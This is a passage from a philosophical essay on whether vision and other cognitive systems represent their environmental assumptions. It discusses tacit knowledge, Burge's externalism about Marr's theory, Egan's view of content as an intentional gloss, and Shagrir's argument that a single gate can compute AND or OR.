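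A computer with nothing but stored statements would be in the same position. Cummins remarks that storing a rule in memory does not get it executed, because something has to pass control to it. If that step required consulting another stored rule, a further step would have to apply that one. At some point the machine must simply be built so that one state leads to the next. The same is true of the edge filter described earlier. Egan points out that Marr and Hildreth do not suppose that the retina explicitly represents the formula they say it computes.

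The regress shows that some rules must go unrepresented, but not which ones. It also concerns rules for moving between states, whereas an environmental assumption is a claim about the world. The digital thermostat described earlier adds its stored number without representing any rule of addition. A visual system could likewise store a claim about surfaces and use it without representing the rules for doing so. The regress is therefore a good reply to someone who thinks a system must represent every rule it follows, but it gives no reason to think that environmental assumptions are wired in.

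What makes stored information explicit is also less clear than it seems. Kirsh (2009), in *Knowledge, explicit vs implicit*, notes that psychologists usually test whether a person can put the information into words. Nothing in the retina would pass that test, so it is useless there. *Explicitness with psychological ground* uses Kirsh's distinction between a structural view, on which information is explicit if the system contains a suitable structure for it, and a process view, on which explicitness depends on how the system can use what it contains. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, proposes counting information as explicit when the system can access it in constant time.

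Binary numerals illustrate the proposal. A binary number is even if its last digit is 0, so a machine can check whether a number is even in one step, however long the number is. To check whether it is divisible by three, the machine has to work through all the digits. The numeral therefore makes explicit whether the number is even but not whether it is divisible by three, at least for a machine that reads digits one at a time. By this standard, an assumption that someone could recover only by tracing all the connections in a network is not explicit in the network, even if the connections determine it completely.

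### A language of a hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans devised a test for cases in which a system stores no statement but may still have more than a disposition to get things right. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) explains and criticises it. Imagine a language with 100 sentences, each joining one of ten names to one of ten predicates. The name *a* refers to John and the predicate *F* means "is bald", so *Fa* means that John is bald.

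A theorist can state the meanings of the 100 sentences in two ways. One theory has 100 axioms, or basic statements, one for each sentence. The other theory is compositional. It has ten axioms for what the names refer to, ten for what the predicates mean, and one for how a name and a predicate combine. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning, so a theorist cannot choose between them by asking what a sentence means.

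Evans thought that the causes of speakers' understanding could show whether the list or the compositional theory describes a speaker correctly. If the list does, the speaker has 100 separate states, and each one causes the understanding of one sentence. If the compositional theory does, the speaker has 20 states. Understanding each sentence involves two of them, and each state is involved in understanding ten sentences.

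The two kinds of speaker differ in how they learn sentences and how they lose them. A compositional speaker who has heard only some of the sentences can understand a new one made of familiar words, while a speaker with a separate state for each sentence must learn all 100 individually. If an injury destroys the compositional speaker's state for *a*, that speaker loses all ten sentences containing *a*. Destroying one of the other speaker's states removes only one sentence.

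A person who could no longer hear the sound of *a* would also lose the same ten sentences, though they might still know what the name refers to. To rule this out, one could present the sentences in writing. One could also teach the speaker that *a* now refers to Mary. If they at once understand all ten sentences differently, the common cause concerns the name's reference and not only its sound.

The philosopher Martin Davies generalised Evans's idea. Where a theory derives several results from one axiom, the system should contain a common cause of the corresponding abilities. A pattern in the abilities is not enough, because the speaker with 100 separate states follows the same pattern as the compositional speaker without a common cause. Davies called a state that meets conditions of this kind *tacit knowledge*, and denied that neural networks could have it. Budding (2025) argues that certain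 architectural features of large language models satisfy his conditions.

*Explanation in Computational Psychology* (Peacocke 1986) makes a related proposal. It adds a "level 1.5" between Marr's computational level and his level of algorithms, where a theorist says what information the algorithm draws on. The two speakers compute the same function but draw on different information, since only one of them uses the fact that *a* refers to John. Two compositional speakers who searched their memories for words in different orders would differ in their algorithms but not at level 1.5. If an environmental assumption belongs to a system that stores no statement of it, level 1.5 seems the right place to describe the assumption.

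Wright notices that Evans counts 20 states although the compositional theory has 21 axioms, and Evans's definition of the states makes the reason fairly clear. Having the state for *a* means being disposed, on hearing *a* joined to any predicate one understands, to judge that the sentence is true if and only if John fits the predicate. The definition already includes combining the name with a predicate, so there is no separate state for the rule of combination. This is one answer to Carroll's tortoise, since the states for the words act together without a further state representing how to combine them.

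Evans did not think tacit knowledge was belief. A rat that has been sick after eating something will avoid it, and we may say that it believes the food is poisonous. But a person with that belief can use it in many ways, such as keeping the food from their family, feeding it to an enemy, or taking a little every day to build up resistance. The rat's supposed belief only ever leads it to avoid the food. Wright agrees that the states for *a* and *F* are like the rat's in this respect, because they only help to produce beliefs about what sentences mean.

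Wright's main objection concerns content. Suppose the evidence from learning and loss shows that one state lies behind the understanding of all ten sentences with *a*. A theorist could report this without an axiom about what *a* refers to, by keeping the list of 100 meanings and adding that a single brain state is involved in these ten. One can reply that the axiom also predicts that a speaker who learns a new predicate meaning "is tall" will understand at once that the new sentence with *a* is about John being tall. But the theorist could add that prediction to the list too. Wright therefore seems right that the evidence can show that there is a common cause and what it does, but not whether the content is a property of that cause or part of a convenient way to describe it.

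### The day inside the animal

Psychologists have used "internalised" for regularities they think have become part of an animal. Shepard (2001), in *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world*, argues that natural selection has internalised facts about the world that hold everywhere and never change. His simplest case is the length of the day. Animals raised without daily changes in light and temperature still kept close to a 24-hour cycle of activity.

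The animals kept their rhythm without dawn and dusk, which is good evidence for an internal cause. If they had only been responding to that cue, the rhythm should have disappeared with it, just as the directions to Cummins's house would fail if the neighbours sold their cars. The experiment therefore supports what this report calls a built-in assumption. It does not show that any state of the animal represents the length of the day, because a clock in a cellar also keeps to 24 hours without any such representation.

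Shepard wants to make the same claim about space and motion. He admits that he can't run the same experiment, since nobody can raise an animal outside three-dimensional space. Instead he uses apparent motion, in which a shape flashes alternately in two positions and the viewer seems to see one object moving between them. Nothing moves, so the path must come from the viewer. When the shapes are flat mirror images of each other, people see a rigid shape flip over through the third dimension. When they are mirror-image solid objects, a rigid movement from one to the other would need a fourth dimension, and people never report seeing such a movement. They typically see part of the object swivel as if on a joint.

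In a critique published alongside Shepard's article, the psychologists Michael Kubovy and William Epstein argue that these cases are unlike the 24-hour day. Shepard holds that the paths people see follow kinematic geometry, the mathematics of how rigid bodies can move between positions. But no real movement can violate this geometry, so it is hard to say which regularity in the movements of objects the visual system has picked up. The day has a definite length that an animal's rhythm can match. They also point out that evolution could have acted only on the perception of real motion, and that Shepard has no convincing evidence that the principles he finds in apparent motion govern the perception of real motion. The evidence supports saying that the visual system proceeds *as if* it knew the geometry, and in their view, saying that it has internalised the geometry adds nothing.

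The objection is persuasive for kinematic geometry, but it doesn't apply to every assumption in vision. Objects could have been less rigid and surfaces could have been spiky, so a visual system could fit or fail to fit the facts about them. An animal's 24-hour rhythm continues when the cue is gone, whereas a visual constraint only affects how the system interprets an image. Experimenters therefore can't test for the constraint by removing the input and seeing what remains, and they need other kinds of evidence.

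### Four tests on the stereo network

The arguments so far suggest four kinds of evidence: whether the assumption has one identifiable cause, whether damage can selectively remove its effects, whether learning can change it, and whether other processes use it. Marr and Poggio's stereo network is simple enough to check for each. Its inhibitory connections implement the assumption that each point has only one depth.

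The nine-cell version has 36 of these connections, four leading into each cell. In the formula, one number, ε, sets the strength of them all, so a programmer can switch off the assumption everywhere by setting ε to zero. In a network of nerve cells, each connection would have its own strength, and their strengths would have no common cause unless something such as a shared chemical signal or a rule of growth controlled them together. The test's result therefore depends on how one builds the network, even if the function it computes stays the same.

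Selective damage can show that an assumption belongs to the system. Removing all the inhibition, as in the earlier example, is selective because it removes the one-depth assumption but leaves the preference for smooth surfaces. Cutting the fibres from one eye would ruin the matching altogether and so reveal nothing about either assumption. The damage test also distinguishes the one-depth assumption from vision's dependence on light travelling in straight lines, since nobody has found a part of the visual system whose removal would end that dependence.

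Suppose we cut only the eight inhibitory connections that lead into L1–R2 and L2–R3, the two cells that stand for one particular wrong depth. At the first step each has one active neighbour and no inhibition, so each gets 1 + 1 = 2 and stays on. At the second step the other cell is still on, so each gets 2 again. The three correct matches also stay on, with totals of 2¾, 2½ and 2¾. The network settles with the first two dots at two depths each and the third at one, and the other false matches still turn off.

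A network of nerve cells could therefore lose the assumption bit by bit. In this respect it is more like the speaker with 100 separate states than the one with 20. The inhibitory connections are still an identifiable feature, because they all link rival matches for the same dot, and that is enough for a built-in assumption. But without a common cause, they fall short of Davies's standard. "Each point has one depth" is then the theorist's summary of what many separate connections do.

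The 1976 network does not learn. If we put it in a world where one speck often hid another from the left eye only, so that one dot on the left really did match two on the right, it would keep making the same mistakes. Marr and Poggio chose the connections because of a fact about surfaces, so the fact is linked to the wiring through their choice. One could add a rule that strengthens inhibition between two cells when they are seldom both right. If inhibition then grew in the ordinary world and stayed weak in the world of hidden specks, this would show that the fact about surfaces explains the wiring. But it would not show that the network represented the fact, because a fact can shape something without being represented in it, as where people walk shapes a path worn across a lawn.

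The network clearly fails the test of use by other processes. Suppose a later process compares vision with touch, and a mark feels nearer than the network's output indicates. The fact that a mark has only one depth would be useful to this process. It can receive the network's output, the pattern of active cells, but it cannot use the inhibitory connections as a premise, so the constraint would have to be built into it separately. If a single stored entry governed both the matching and the comparison with touch, just as three programs in the digital thermostat use one number, there would be a good case for calling the assumption represented.

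Psychologists can try something similar in people by changing what they believe. Pylyshyn, in *Is Vision Continuous with Cognition?*, calls a process cognitively penetrable if beliefs and goals alter what it computes in a way that makes sense given their content. Solving a crossword is penetrable, since a hint changes the answer. Pylyshyn argues that early vision, including the recovery of three-dimensional shape, is not penetrable, and that natural constraints "have been compiled into the visual system". Many experiments seem to show the opposite. For instance, people need a longer look to recognise a black ace of hearts than an ordinary card. He attributes such effects to attention, which acts before early vision, or to identifying the object, which comes after it.

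If Pylyshyn is right, a viewer's beliefs about surfaces cannot correct the assumptions of early vision. This is consistent with those assumptions being built in, but doesn't establish that they are. Pylyshyn allows that parts of early vision influence one another, so several of them could share a stored assumption that beliefs cannot change. To test for a shared assumption, experimenters would have to look for errors that occur together in different visual tasks, such as judging depth and judging motion, and that disappear together when training corrects one of them.

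## Is content part of the theory, or of the way the theory is presented?

Wright's objection to Evans left open whether an internal state really has the content a theorist gives it. In *Individualism and Psychology* (1986), the philosopher Tyler Burge argued that Marr's theory of vision, at least, depends on content. On his reading, Marr identifies visual states by what they represent, and what they represent depends on the world around the perceiver. The dispute that followed was largely about which of Marr's statements belong to his theory and which only help people understand it.

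### Burge's argument

Burge was attacking individualism, the view that two people who are physically identical must be psychologically identical. His argument built on a story by the philosopher Hilary Putnam about a planet called Twin Earth. It is just like our planet, except that the liquid in its lakes and rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up. A person here and their physical duplicate there may both say that cold water is good to drink, but they are talking about different liquids. Philosophers call a content *wide* if it depends on the environment in this way, and *narrow* if physical duplicates share it wherever they live.

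Machines can produce messages with wide contents as well. In *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, Egan (1991) imagines two identical answering machines that make the same sounds. Callers to a customer from the singles market hear "I love you" and a request to leave a message, while callers to the Isle of View Hotel hear the hotel's name and the same request. The messages differ only because the machines are in different places. Anyone repairing them would count them as two copies of one machine, and Egan takes much the same view of visual systems.

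Egan sets out Burge's argument about Marr in seven steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Marr's theory is *intentional*, meaning that it describes states as being about things.
2. The theory identifies its basic representations, and the information they carry, by the physical things that normally cause them and to which they normally apply.
3. So if those things had regularly been different, the perceiver's visual states would have carried different information and had different contents.
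4. We can conceive of a world with such differences, perhaps even with other laws of optics, in which exactly the same events happen in the perceiver's eyes and nervous system.
5. In that world the perceiver's states would have different contents, although nothing in the body had changed.
6. The theory classifies at least some perceptual states by their content.
7. So the theory puts physically identical perceivers in different visual states, and individualism is false of it.

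Burge illustrated the fourth and fifth steps with shadows and cracks. Suppose a person's visual system goes into a certain state whenever a small shadow falls on a surface. Occasionally a crack of the same size causes the state, and the person mistakes the crack for a shadow. Now imagine a physical duplicate in a world where light behaves differently, so that no shadows of that kind are visible and cracks regularly cause the state. Burge holds that the duplicate's state represents cracks. If both face a crack, their retinas receive the same pattern and their brains respond with the same activity, but the person is mistaken and the duplicate sees correctly.

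The second step needs support from Marr's practice, which provides a good deal. Francescotti (1991), in *Externalism and Marr's Theory of Vision*, finds three ways Marr refers to the environment. Marr asks about it directly, for example when he asks how people see the shapes of objects. He relies on constraints, such as the fact that creases and shadows have definite locations. He also considers how people relate to their surroundings when he decides what a state represents. For example, he proposed that people represent solid shapes as generalised cones, the surfaces that a cross-section traces as it moves along an axis. He based this proposal on assumptions about how silhouettes relate to objects, such as that points close together in an image are close together on the object. Burge infers that if Marr had studied creatures that dealt successfully with a different set of visible properties,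 he would have credited them with different representations, even if their physical mechanisms were the same as ours.

Francescotti thinks the inference confuses how a theorist finds out what an internal state is like with what makes it that kind of state. A fact may help with the first without contributing to the second. A geologist may use the valley where a stone lay to identify it as granite, but it would be granite anywhere. Francescotti imagines psychologists who believe that content depends only on the brain. To study an unfamiliar animal, they would still have to find out whether it can tell edges from shadows, whether it sees depth, and in what conditions. They could follow Marr's methods throughout without giving up that belief.

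Burge could answer that a system counts as processing information about something only if it mostly gets that thing right. Francescotti replies that Marr assumes this only about typical humans, so an individual in a badly matched environment could be wrong most of the time. This reply is less convincing, because the creatures Burge has in mind are well matched to their own world. But Francescotti is right on the main point, which is that Marr's interest in the environment is compatible with either view of content and so cannot by itself establish the second step.

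### One content for both worlds

In *Seeing What Is Not There* (1989), Gabriel Segal rejected the second step. If shadows cause a state in one world and cracks cause the same state in the other, he argued, the theorist can give the state a single broader content that covers both. The two perceivers then represent the same thing, and the person on Earth who faces a crack is not mistaken, at least at this stage of vision, because the state never stood for shadows in particular. Segal judges what a state represents by how later processes use it. In a phrase that Egan quotes, the content is "tightly constrained by what is exploited at the next stage".

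The details of Marr's theory provide some support for Segal's view. Marr's program records the same kind of edge segment whether the edge comes from a change in lighting, such as a shadow, or a change in depth, such as a crack, so even on Earth it doesn't distinguish the two at this stage. A person who mistakes a crack for a shadow must be making the mistake at a later stage.

But a narrow content has to be the same in every world where the perceiver's physical duplicates might live, so a content that covers only two worlds is not narrow. In a third world, something other than shadows or cracks might cause the state. In a footnote to her 1991 paper, Egan objects that Segal's contents would have to be "wildly disjunctive", listing everything that might normally cause the state in some world. An abstract property of the image, without any interpretation, seems to explain later processing just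 as well as such a content would.

### Representations of nothing

Burge and Segal both start from the view that Marr's theory describes states as being about things. The linguist Noam Chomsky denies this. In the experiments behind theories like Ullman's, people see a rotating cube. Chomsky pointed out in 1995 that the same internal structure could result from a real cube, brief flashes on a screen, some other stimulation of the retina, or imagining a cube. He saw no further question about which of these the structure represents, or about whether a frog's visual state represents a fly or a moving dot. Marr called vision a mapping from one representation to another, but in Chomsky's view "representation" here does not mean "representation of" anything.

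Chomsky's idea goes back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. For Goodman, a picture of a unicorn is a unicorn-picture, a certain kind of picture, and not a picture related to a unicorn, since there are none. Chomsky would likewise speak of cube-representations and classify them by their role in processing. He would also drop talk of visual systems solving problems or making errors, which he thinks reflects our parochial interests and has no place in science. Marr does talk of edges and objects, but Chomsky calls this informal presentation, "intended for general motivation".

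Egan agrees with that last remark more than with the rest. She objects that an intelligent system has many kinds of states between its input and its output, and that on Chomsky's view nothing distinguishes the representations from the other states. She also thinks he needs the notions of success and failure that he rejects. He wants theories of vision and language to explain capacities, which people can exercise well or badly. If a theorist may never say that a person saw an edge or missed it, it is hard to show that the theory explains how people see.

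Egan places the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that cognitive science is mostly about states with content, at the other extreme. She calls his position Hyper Representationalism. It requires that states can misrepresent; that they have their contents essentially, so a state with different content would be a different type of state; and that some natural relation, such as causation or evolutionary function, fixes what each state is about. Egan keeps only the first requirement, and she reinterprets it.

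### What the mechanism computes

Egan replies to Burge by distinguishing a theory from its exposition. The 1992 paper uses an example from physics, in which James Clerk Maxwell explained Michael Faraday's lines of force by comparing them to liquid flowing through tubes. The comparison helped readers follow unfamiliar mathematics, but nobody would conclude that the theory of electromagnetism is about tubes. Egan thinks Burge made this kind of mistake by treating everything Marr wrote about visual states as part of the theory.

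To support this, Egan imagines moving a person of whom Marr's theory is true to a world where, by Burge's account, her visual states would have different contents. If those contents were part of the theory, it would stop being true of her. Yet her visual system would compute the same functions by the same algorithms in the same nerve cells. Only the everyday description of what it computes might change. Egan admits that this does not prove the theory is free of content, since it could contain narrow contents, which would not change with the move. She relies on her objection to Segal to rule those out.

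Marr's account of the retina fits Egan's reading well. He grants that the retina does many things, but accepts the formula for his edge filter, ∇²G, as an adequate computational description of it. The formula is what Egan later called a *function-theoretic description*, which specifies the mathematical function a mechanism computes without mentioning the environment. A mechanism that fits the description would still fit it if light behaved differently, or if the mechanism were part of a brain in a vat. The filter is probably the easiest case for her. Marr describes later stages of vision as representing the depth and orientation of surfaces, and there Egan has to treat more of his wording as exposition.

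The rest of the body doesn't matter to the description either. Egan borrows an example from Martin Davies in which one component of a creature's visual system, the "visex", works out the surfaces of objects from differences between the two eyes' images. A physically identical component, the "audex", works out properties of sounds in another creature's auditory system. If a surgeon swapped the two components, neither creature would behave differently. Egan concludes that they are the same computational mechanism, although one serves sight and the other hearing.

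Another example comes from a theory of reaching by Shadmehr and Wise (2005), which Egan uses alongside Marr's. To pick up a cup, the brain first works out where the hand is from the angles of the joints and signals from the muscles. It then subtracts the hand's position from the cup's, and converts the difference into changes in the angles of the joints. Suppose that, on a grid centred on the point where the person is looking, the hand is at (10, 5) and the cup at (40, 45), in centimetres. The subtraction gives

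(40, 45) − (10, 5) = (30, 40)

so the hand has to move 30 centimetres across and 40 up. Egan compares this to a sailor who knows where the ship and a buried treasure lie relative to the home port. If the ship is 10 miles east and 5 north of the port, and the treasure is 40 miles east and 45 north, the same subtraction gives the course. The description "subtracts one vector from another" covers the brain and the sailor alike, and it lets a theorist use whatever mathematicians and engineers already know about how to subtract vectors.

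One kind of content does enter the theory in this way. Like the voltages in the adder, the inputs and outputs of any mechanism that computes a function stand for numbers or vectors, which Egan calls its *mathematical contents*. These contents are essential to the mechanism's description, so Chomsky was wrong that the internal structures represent nothing. But Egan warns against concluding that vision is really about numbers. A nerve cell could not be causally related to a vector, and theorists describe mechanisms mathematically because it helps them capture the causes at work. In her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, Egan sees "little point" in asking whether the structures really represent particular vectors.

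### Edges, shadows and edgedows

People who want to know how they see will not be satisfied with a list of functions. So theorists also describe the filter's inputs as representing light, and later structures as representing edges and surfaces. Theorists of reaching speak of the positions of hands and cups. These are *cognitive contents*, which concern what the task is about. To show how theorists choose them, Egan adapts a story from Segal.

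A mechanism called Visua computes the depth of nearby surfaces from the difference between the two eyes' images. Its states vary with the edges of objects, and the textbook describes them as representing edges. Twin Earth has a physical duplicate, Twin Visua. Light behaves differently there, so Twin Visua's states vary with shadows instead of edges. Tracking shadows happens to help the creatures there see what is where, so Twin Visua is a visual mechanism too.

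An editor now asks the textbook's author for a single edition to sell on both planets. The mathematics, algorithms and anatomy can stay, because they are the same for both mechanisms. But "edge" is wrong for Twin Earth and "shadow" is wrong for Earth, so the author invents the word "edgedow" for a property that covers both. Sales fall on Earth. Readers dislike the new word, and those on each planet need an appendix explaining how edgedows relate to what they see. The editor also gives up on an edition that would suit any planet. Instead, each planet gets its own interpretation, printed alongside a common account of the mechanism.

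"Edgedow" is like the broader content that Segal proposed. But Segal thought the theory really attributes the broader content to both perceivers, while for Egan "edgedow" is neither more nor less correct than "edge". The two words suit different readers, and the mechanism would be the same whichever was used. "Edgedow" is not narrow either, since on a third planet the same state might respond to something that is neither an edge nor a shadow.

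A story about textbook sales cannot rule out that something else settles what Visua represents. A critic could hold that evolution settles it, so that Visua represents edges and Twin Visua represents shadows, regardless of textbook sales. Egan doubts this because of an example that philosophers have debated for decades. A frog shoots out its tongue at any small dark thing that moves across its field of view. This is usually a fly, but the frog will also snap at a BB, a small metal pellet. The internal state that triggers the tongue could represent a fly, food, a fly or a BB, or just a small dark moving thing.

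The natural relations that Fodor and others propose do not easily determine which of these the frog's state represents. If a state represents whatever causes it, then this one represents both the fly and the dark patch that the fly casts on the frog's retina, since both cause it. If a state represents whatever it evolved to indicate, we need to know what that was. Egan observes in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* that supporters of the evolutionary view have variously proposed the fly, frog food and the small dark moving thing. A state that always occurs with flies also occurs with undetached parts of flies, and detecting those would feed the frog equally well.

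Egan thinks the choice of content depends on what the theorist wants to explain. Someone who studies the frog's place in its environment will find it natural to say that the state represents flies. Someone who wants to know how the process keeps the frog alive may prefer to say that it represents food, and someone who studies how the visual mechanism works may prefer to say that it represents a small dark moving thing. Whether the frog makes a mistake also depends on this choice. When the frog snaps at a BB, its state is inaccurate if it represents a fly, but accurate if it represents a small dark moving thing.

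The same considerations can lead a theorist to choose a proximal content over a distal one. Egan points out that edge structures in Marr's theory have such varied causes that it may be easier to describe them as representing sharp changes in the image. The theorist doesn't have to choose one content for every purpose. The same structure can have a mathematical content in the theory, one cognitive content in a lecture on early vision, and another in an account of how people avoid walking into tables.

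### What the gloss is for

Egan calls the assignment of cognitive contents an *intentional gloss*. She contrasts it with the *theory proper*, which describes the function, the algorithm, the structures that carry the computation and the processes that operate on them. The theory proper is, strictly speaking, enough to explain how the mechanism succeeds, but Egan says the gloss still serves several purposes for the people who use the theory.

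The main purpose of content is to connect the theory with the capacity it explains, or in Egan's phrase, to be the "connective tissue" between them. Vision scientists start from the fact that people can see what is where, which is already a description in terms of content, and they end with Laplacians and thresholds. A reader could follow every equation without realising that it bears on seeing, until the theorist adds that this output represents an edge. In her 1992 paper, Egan similarly says that describing the visex as representing surfaces and the audex as representing sounds helps people understand what each component contributes to the whole animal.

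The gloss also determines whether a mechanism's run counts as correct or as a mistake, such as taking a shadow for an edge. People misjudge the whole space in an Ames room, whose slanting walls look square from one viewpoint. Egan suggests that if people normally lived in such surroundings, where computing the function did not help them see, there might be no reason to give the states any cognitive content. A mechanism can also make mathematical errors, like the cash register with a jammed circuit, but these errors do not depend on the gloss.

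Researchers sometimes ascribe content before they have a theory for it to gloss. They may say that people recover "shape from shading" years before anyone can specify the function or find the structures that compute it. Egan calls such content a "temporary placeholder". Researchers use it to decide what sort of mechanism to look for, and once the mechanism is known, the same words become a gloss on it.

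Egan denies that content is a useful fiction, though her view may seem to imply it. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, presents the view as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism. Egan argues that fictional objects cannot cause anything, whereas representations are supposed to play causal roles in thought and perception. On her view they do, because the vehicles are real. She compares them to genes. Molecular biologists group chemical structures by their power to produce proteins and ignore much of the underlying chemistry, but this gives no reason to doubt that genes exist. Egan also distinguishes her view from interpretivism, which she associates with Dennett, because the vehicles would play the same causal roles even if no theorist had ever interpreted them.

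This argument shows that the vehicles are not fictions, but a fictionalist about content could grant that. Egan's account of how a content is justified offers a better reply. A theorist who interpreted some state of a machine as the Dow Jones share index would need evidence that the state rises and falls with the market, which, barring a miracle, requires a causal connection between them. The machine must also use the state in a way that helps with the task. Facts like these rule out most contents, and the theorist chooses among the few that remain according to the purposes of the theory. This choice does not make the content a fiction, just as a road's slope is not made up because whether it runs uphill depends on which way we are walking.

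Egan accepts that content causes nothing and causally explains nothing. Saying that the frog's state represents a fly draws attention to what usually produces that state, and saying that it represents food, to what happens after the frog swallows. On her view, those causes and effects provide the causal explanation.

### Where the facts about the environment go

Egan's view of where environmental assumptions belong has changed. In the 1992 paper, she held that the main goal of a computational theory is to describe a mechanism. She thought that explaining how the mechanism helps an animal to succeed was a further task, which required a theory "supplemented by further assumptions about the normal environment". On this view, the fact that most objects are rigid is an addition to Ullman's theory, not part of it.

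By 2013 Egan had a broader view of what a computational theory has to explain. She starts from people's success at seeing and grasping, and asks how they manage it. The function-theoretic description cannot explain this alone, so the theory must also state what about our world makes the function worth computing. She therefore counts Marr and Hildreth's spatial coincidence assumption as part of the theory proper, and in a footnote she adds the rigidity and continuity constraints.

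*A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (2020) calls these facts the *ecological component* of the theory, a term Egan keeps in the 2025 book. In her summary of the book, she describes the component as general facts about the organism's normal environment, including reliable correlations between things in it and structures inside the organism. The change brings her closer to a reading of Marr in *Content individuation in Marr's theory of vision*, which divides his computational explanation into a "what" part, about processing information, and a "why" part, which introduces the constraints.

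Throughout these changes, Egan has held that the environment does not determine which mechanism a creature has. The philosopher Mohan Matthen accused her of ignoring the environment, and pointed out that Marr thought perceptual systems often solve their problems by relying on facts about the world. In *Explaining Representation*, Egan agreed that a theorist must study such facts and that a theory must include them. But she saw no argument for "building environmental contingencies into the characterization of the system itself". An Ullman-style mechanism in a world of rubber would be the same mechanism, though it would usually fail. Egan has also always kept content out of the theory. The theory may include the fact that a structure normally occurs when an edge is in view, but the statement that the structure represents an edge stays in the gloss.

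The change does affect her first argument against Burge. In 1991 she relied on the idea that Marr's theory would remain true of a person moved to another world. If the rigidity of objects is part of the theory, part of the theory would be false of a person in the rubber world. Only the description of the mechanism would remain true there, so her argument has to be about that description. It then depends on Francescotti's distinction between the facts a theory mentions and the facts that make a state the type of state it is.

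A sentence such as "the visual system assumes that objects are rigid" combines two claims with different standing. The first is that objects are mostly rigid and that the mechanism succeeds because they are. On Egan's later view, nobody can explain seeing without stating conditions of success like this one. The second is that the system takes objects to be rigid, which on her view could only be a gloss. Calling content a gloss therefore doesn't imply that the assumptions of vision science are optional.

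Egan's view also allows for a difference between a built-in and a represented assumption, but it changes what the difference amounts to. The digital thermostat still has a state in memory that three programs use and whose mathematical content is 1.0, which the thermostat with the shifted dial lacks. Egan can count that state as a real vehicle. She would put the further claim that the number is about the walls of the house in the gloss.

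## Can a mechanism be identified and explained without saying what its states represent?

If content is only a gloss, as Egan holds, a theorist must be able to identify a vehicle and the function it helps to compute without relying on what the vehicle represents. Several critics deny that this is possible. Others object that an explanation of seeing or reaching is incomplete unless it mentions content.

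### AND or OR?

In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir (2026) describes an electronic gate with two inputs and one output. Each is either low (under 5 volts) or high (5 to 10 volts), and the output is low only when both inputs are low. To treat the device as a logic gate, we have to decide which voltage range counts as "true" (T) and which as "false" (F).

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is true | If low is true |
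|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | T, T → T | F, F → F |
| high | low | high | T, F → T | F, T → F |
| low | high | high | F, T → T | T, F → F |
| low | low | low | F, F → F | T, T → T |

If high counts as true, the output is true when at least one input is, so the gate computes OR. If low counts as true, the output is true only when both inputs are, so the same gate computes AND.

An adding circuit, as we saw, can be taken for a multiplier. Shagrir's example of a logic gate goes further, because each of the gate's two descriptions can explain something the other does not. Suppose the gate connects two pressure sensors on a robot's gripping surface to the motor that moves its arm. In one robot, a sensor sends a high voltage when pressed, and a high output moves the arm. The arm moves when something touches either side, and we would explain this by saying that the gate computes OR.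 In another robot with the same gate, a pressed sensor sends a low voltage and a low output moves the arm. This arm moves only when something touches both sides, and we would explain that by saying that the gate computes AND.

The gate is the same in both robots, so something outside it must determine which function it computes. Shagrir proposes that the function depends on what the voltages represent. If high voltages represent pressure, the gate computes OR, and if low voltages do, it computes AND. This would be a serious problem for Egan, because if content determines which function a mechanism computes, and content is a gloss, then the function-theoretic description is partly a gloss too.

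Egan (2026), in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, answers that the facts outside the gate are causal facts, not facts about what represents what. This seems right, since an engineer could predict every movement of both arms from the wiring diagrams without saying that a voltage represents pressure. Egan adds that how the gate responds to its inputs is an internal fact about it, and that specifying this fact leaves nothing indeterminate about the gate's computational description. But this internal fact is the same in both robots, so it can't be what makes the gate an OR gate in one and an AND gate in the other.

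Egan could identify the gate by its voltages alone, which are the same wherever we install it. But Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) point out in *The indeterminacy of computation* that two AND gates that worked in different voltage ranges would then no longer compute the same function, and neither would an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one. They also consider saying only that the gate computes "either AND or OR", but find this less informative than either description alone. If Egan instead says that the gate computes OR in one robot and AND in the other, moving a mechanism can change which function it computes. This would weaken her argument about the visex and the audex, which she counted as one computational mechanism despite their different surroundings.

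### Which voltages belong together?

In this example everyone agrees that the gate has two kinds of state, high and low. In *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), Shagrir describes a gate for which even the number of kinds is in doubt. Its voltages can be low (0 to 3 volts), medium (4 to 6) or high (7 to 10). Its output is high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and medium otherwise.

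If we count high voltages as 1 and medium and low voltages as 0, the gate computes AND, because its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If we count medium voltages as 1 too, it computes OR. For example, one high and one low input give a medium output, which is 1, 0 → 0 on the first grouping and 1, 0 → 1 on the second. Regrouping the voltages changes which physical states count as the same vehicle. It does not simply swap the labels, since higher voltages stand for 1 both times.

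Shagrir combines this gate with a similar one to make a small adder. Given 1 and 1, the pair outputs 1 and 0, which is two in binary. If we group medium voltages with high instead of low, the same pair consists of two OR gates, and the same run outputs 1 and 1. Shagrir argues that when we use the pair to add, we count only the first description as what it computes, so something must select that description, and he thinks the selection depends on content. If low and medium voltages both represent zero and high voltages represent one, the three-range gate computes AND.

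Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, propose a way to select a computational description without appealing to representational content. They imagine a kind of plankton with two light receptors. It drifts when neither receptor gets any light, swims upward when both get bright light, and moves sideways in every other case. If this behaviour helps it find food near the surface, what matters is whether it swims upward. It does so only if both receptors get bright light, so its visual system computes AND. If the behaviour instead helps it get away from competitors, what matters is whether it moves at all. It does so if either receptor gets any light, so the system computes OR. On this proposal, the behaviour's biological function determines which light levels and movements are grouped together, and nothing in the plankton has to represent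 food or competitors.

But the plankton responds to light in the same way in both situations, and a single table with three kinds of light and three kinds of movement describes all its responses. So we may have changed only what we want to explain about the plankton, not which computation it performs. In that case, the choice of vehicles would depend on the theorist's purposes. Egan thinks this is true of content, but she wants to be a realist about vehicles.

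Egan could reply that the rest of the mechanism usually determines how to group its states. If a motor starts only above 7 volts, low and medium voltages have the same effect on it, whatever anyone wants to explain. Fresco and colleagues also look inside the system first, and appeal to the environment only when that fails, as it does with the plankton, where all three kinds of movement matter to the animal. Shagrir is therefore right that we can't always work out which function a mechanism computes by examining the mechanism alone. But he has not shown that we need to add content, because the wiring, the later stages and the biological function can also determine this.

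### Numbers or presidents?

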